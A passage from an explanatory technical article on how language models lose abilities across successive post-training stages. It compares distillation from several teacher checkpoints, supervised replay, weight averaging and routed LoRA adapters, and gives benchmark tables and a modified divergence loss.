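The second teacher is a separately trained specialist, like those in a rewarded soup, so this method can do more than recover lost abilities. The student learns from the specialist without any weight averaging. A developer could add a new objective the same way, by training a specialist from a shared checkpoint and distilling it into the current model alongside the older teachers.

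Distillation worked quickly, raising accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps. This was about the teacher's level. GRPO reached 91.0% after 25 steps. The next table gives scores on ArenaHard v2, which measures how well a model answers difficult or creative requests.

| Method | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
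| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

The comparison leaves out the substantial RLHF training needed to produce the preference teacher. Distillation can quickly transfer an ability that one checkpoint already has, but it doesn't replace the training that produced the ability. NVIDIA's figures measure speed, and four more stages of reinforcement learning followed distillation, so the figures don't show how much the finished model would have forgotten without it.

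### Forgetting and recovery across four stages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting in *ACLArena*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, then on question answering with a search tool, then on e-commerce tasks with up to fifteen tools, and finally on following instructions. They then tried several ways to recover what the model had lost. The table gives scores on one test for each stage.

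| Model | Mathematics | Search | E-commerce | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| After mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| After search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| After e-commerce | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| After instructions (final) | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Final, then distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Final, then supervised replay | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
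| Equal average of the four stages | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Separate adapters with a router | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

The e-commerce stage wiped out almost all the gains in mathematics and search. Instruction training then restored more than half of the lost search score, even though it included no search tasks. The ability can't have disappeared from the weights, and the e-commerce stage had probably changed how the model approached search questions. Wang and colleagues also compared later checkpoints with the mathematics model, token by token, on text that the mathematics model had written. The later checkpoints nearly always chose the same token where that model had been confident, and most of the changes came at the few points where it had been unsure.

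For distillation, the four stage checkpoints served as teachers, each on its own kind of prompt, and the final model was the student. The student recovered about 70% of the performance lost in mathematics and all of the performance lost in search. Its e-commerce score fell by 1.9 points, which is close to the variation between runs, and its instruction score barely changed.

Plain on-policy distillation had made training collapse on search tasks, so the team modified the loss. When several search queries would work equally well, the usual divergence lets the student settle on one and abandon the rest. Suppose the teacher gives two queries 50% each. However completely the student drops one of them, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, and a student that no longer writes the abandoned query gets no signal to bring it back. Wherever the teacher's uncertainty $H_t$ is above a threshold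 $\alpha$, the team adds the divergence in the other direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}\big] + \gamma\, \mathbf{1}[H_t > \alpha]\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\tilde\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big]$$

Here $\tilde\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}$ keeps only the teacher's most probable tokens, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the addition. The second term grows without limit as the student's probability for either query approaches zero, so the student has to keep some probability on both.

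Supervised replay used correct answers from four specialists, each trained separately, starting from the base model. It recovered mathematics and search at least as well as distillation did, but it lost most of the gain in instruction following, probably because it moved the weights furthest. Supervised training typically moved them three to seven times as far as distillation or reinforcement learning did.

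The average did worst on e-commerce, but it is a poor test of rewarded soups. Wang and colleagues averaged the four successive checkpoints, where a soup would average specialists trained in parallel. If $\delta_k$ is the weight change from stage $k$, the result is

$$\theta_{\mathrm{base}} + \delta_1 + \tfrac34\,\delta_2 + \tfrac12\,\delta_3 + \tfrac14\,\delta_4$$

so the e-commerce change had half its strength and the instruction change a quarter. The experiment is closer to averaging a model with its predecessors, and it suggests that equal shares are a bad choice when a late stage teaches something quite new.

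Wang and colleagues got the best results by first fine-tuning the model on replayed answers, then using reinforcement learning to train separate LoRA adapters rather than a single set of weights, with a router to choose among them. Like HoE, this method protects old abilities by leaving their adapters unchanged. All of these results come from a single order of stages and an 8-billion-parameter model. None of the stages trained the model for a criterion such as harmlessness, where the old and new objectives may require different replies to the same prompt.

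### What happens when distillation is repeated

Distillation can itself cause forgetting if it leaves out a teacher. In another test, Wang and colleagues distilled only the search checkpoint into the model from the e-commerce stage. The model's search score rose from 14.6 to 48.4, above the teacher's 45.2, but its e-commerce score fell from 34.0 to 15.8. They describe the e-commerce ability as largely preserved, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of more than half. The row may contain an error, since four of its other scores are identical to those for supervised replay, but the 15.8 is not one of the duplicates. The e-commerce score was much higher with all four teachers, so a developer restoring an old objective should also include a teacher for the newest one.

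Commercial developers already use distillation. Wang and colleagues report that it is the main way DeepSeek-V4 combines specialists' abilities in the final model. DeepSeek compares teacher and student over the whole vocabulary instead of only on the token the student wrote. In the "Check" and "So" example, the signal from a single token is either 1.10 or −0.69, depending on which word the student writes. Using both words every time removes that source of noise. To build Rio 3.5 Open, a model released by the city of Rio de Janeiro, its developers merged the weights of two existing models and then distilled from a stronger one.

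The number of teachers grows over many releases. This adds little computation, because each response still needs a score from only one teacher, but the developer has to store every checkpoint and keep prompts for every objective. For tasks that use tools, the developer also has to keep the old environments working, since the student must act in them. Using only the previous release as the teacher would reduce storage, but any loss would then carry over to the next round. If each round preserved 95% of an old gain, about 60% would remain after ten rounds. Using the checkpoint that was best at the old objective as the teacher each time avoids this compounding, but is suitable only if the developer still wants that checkpoint's behaviour.
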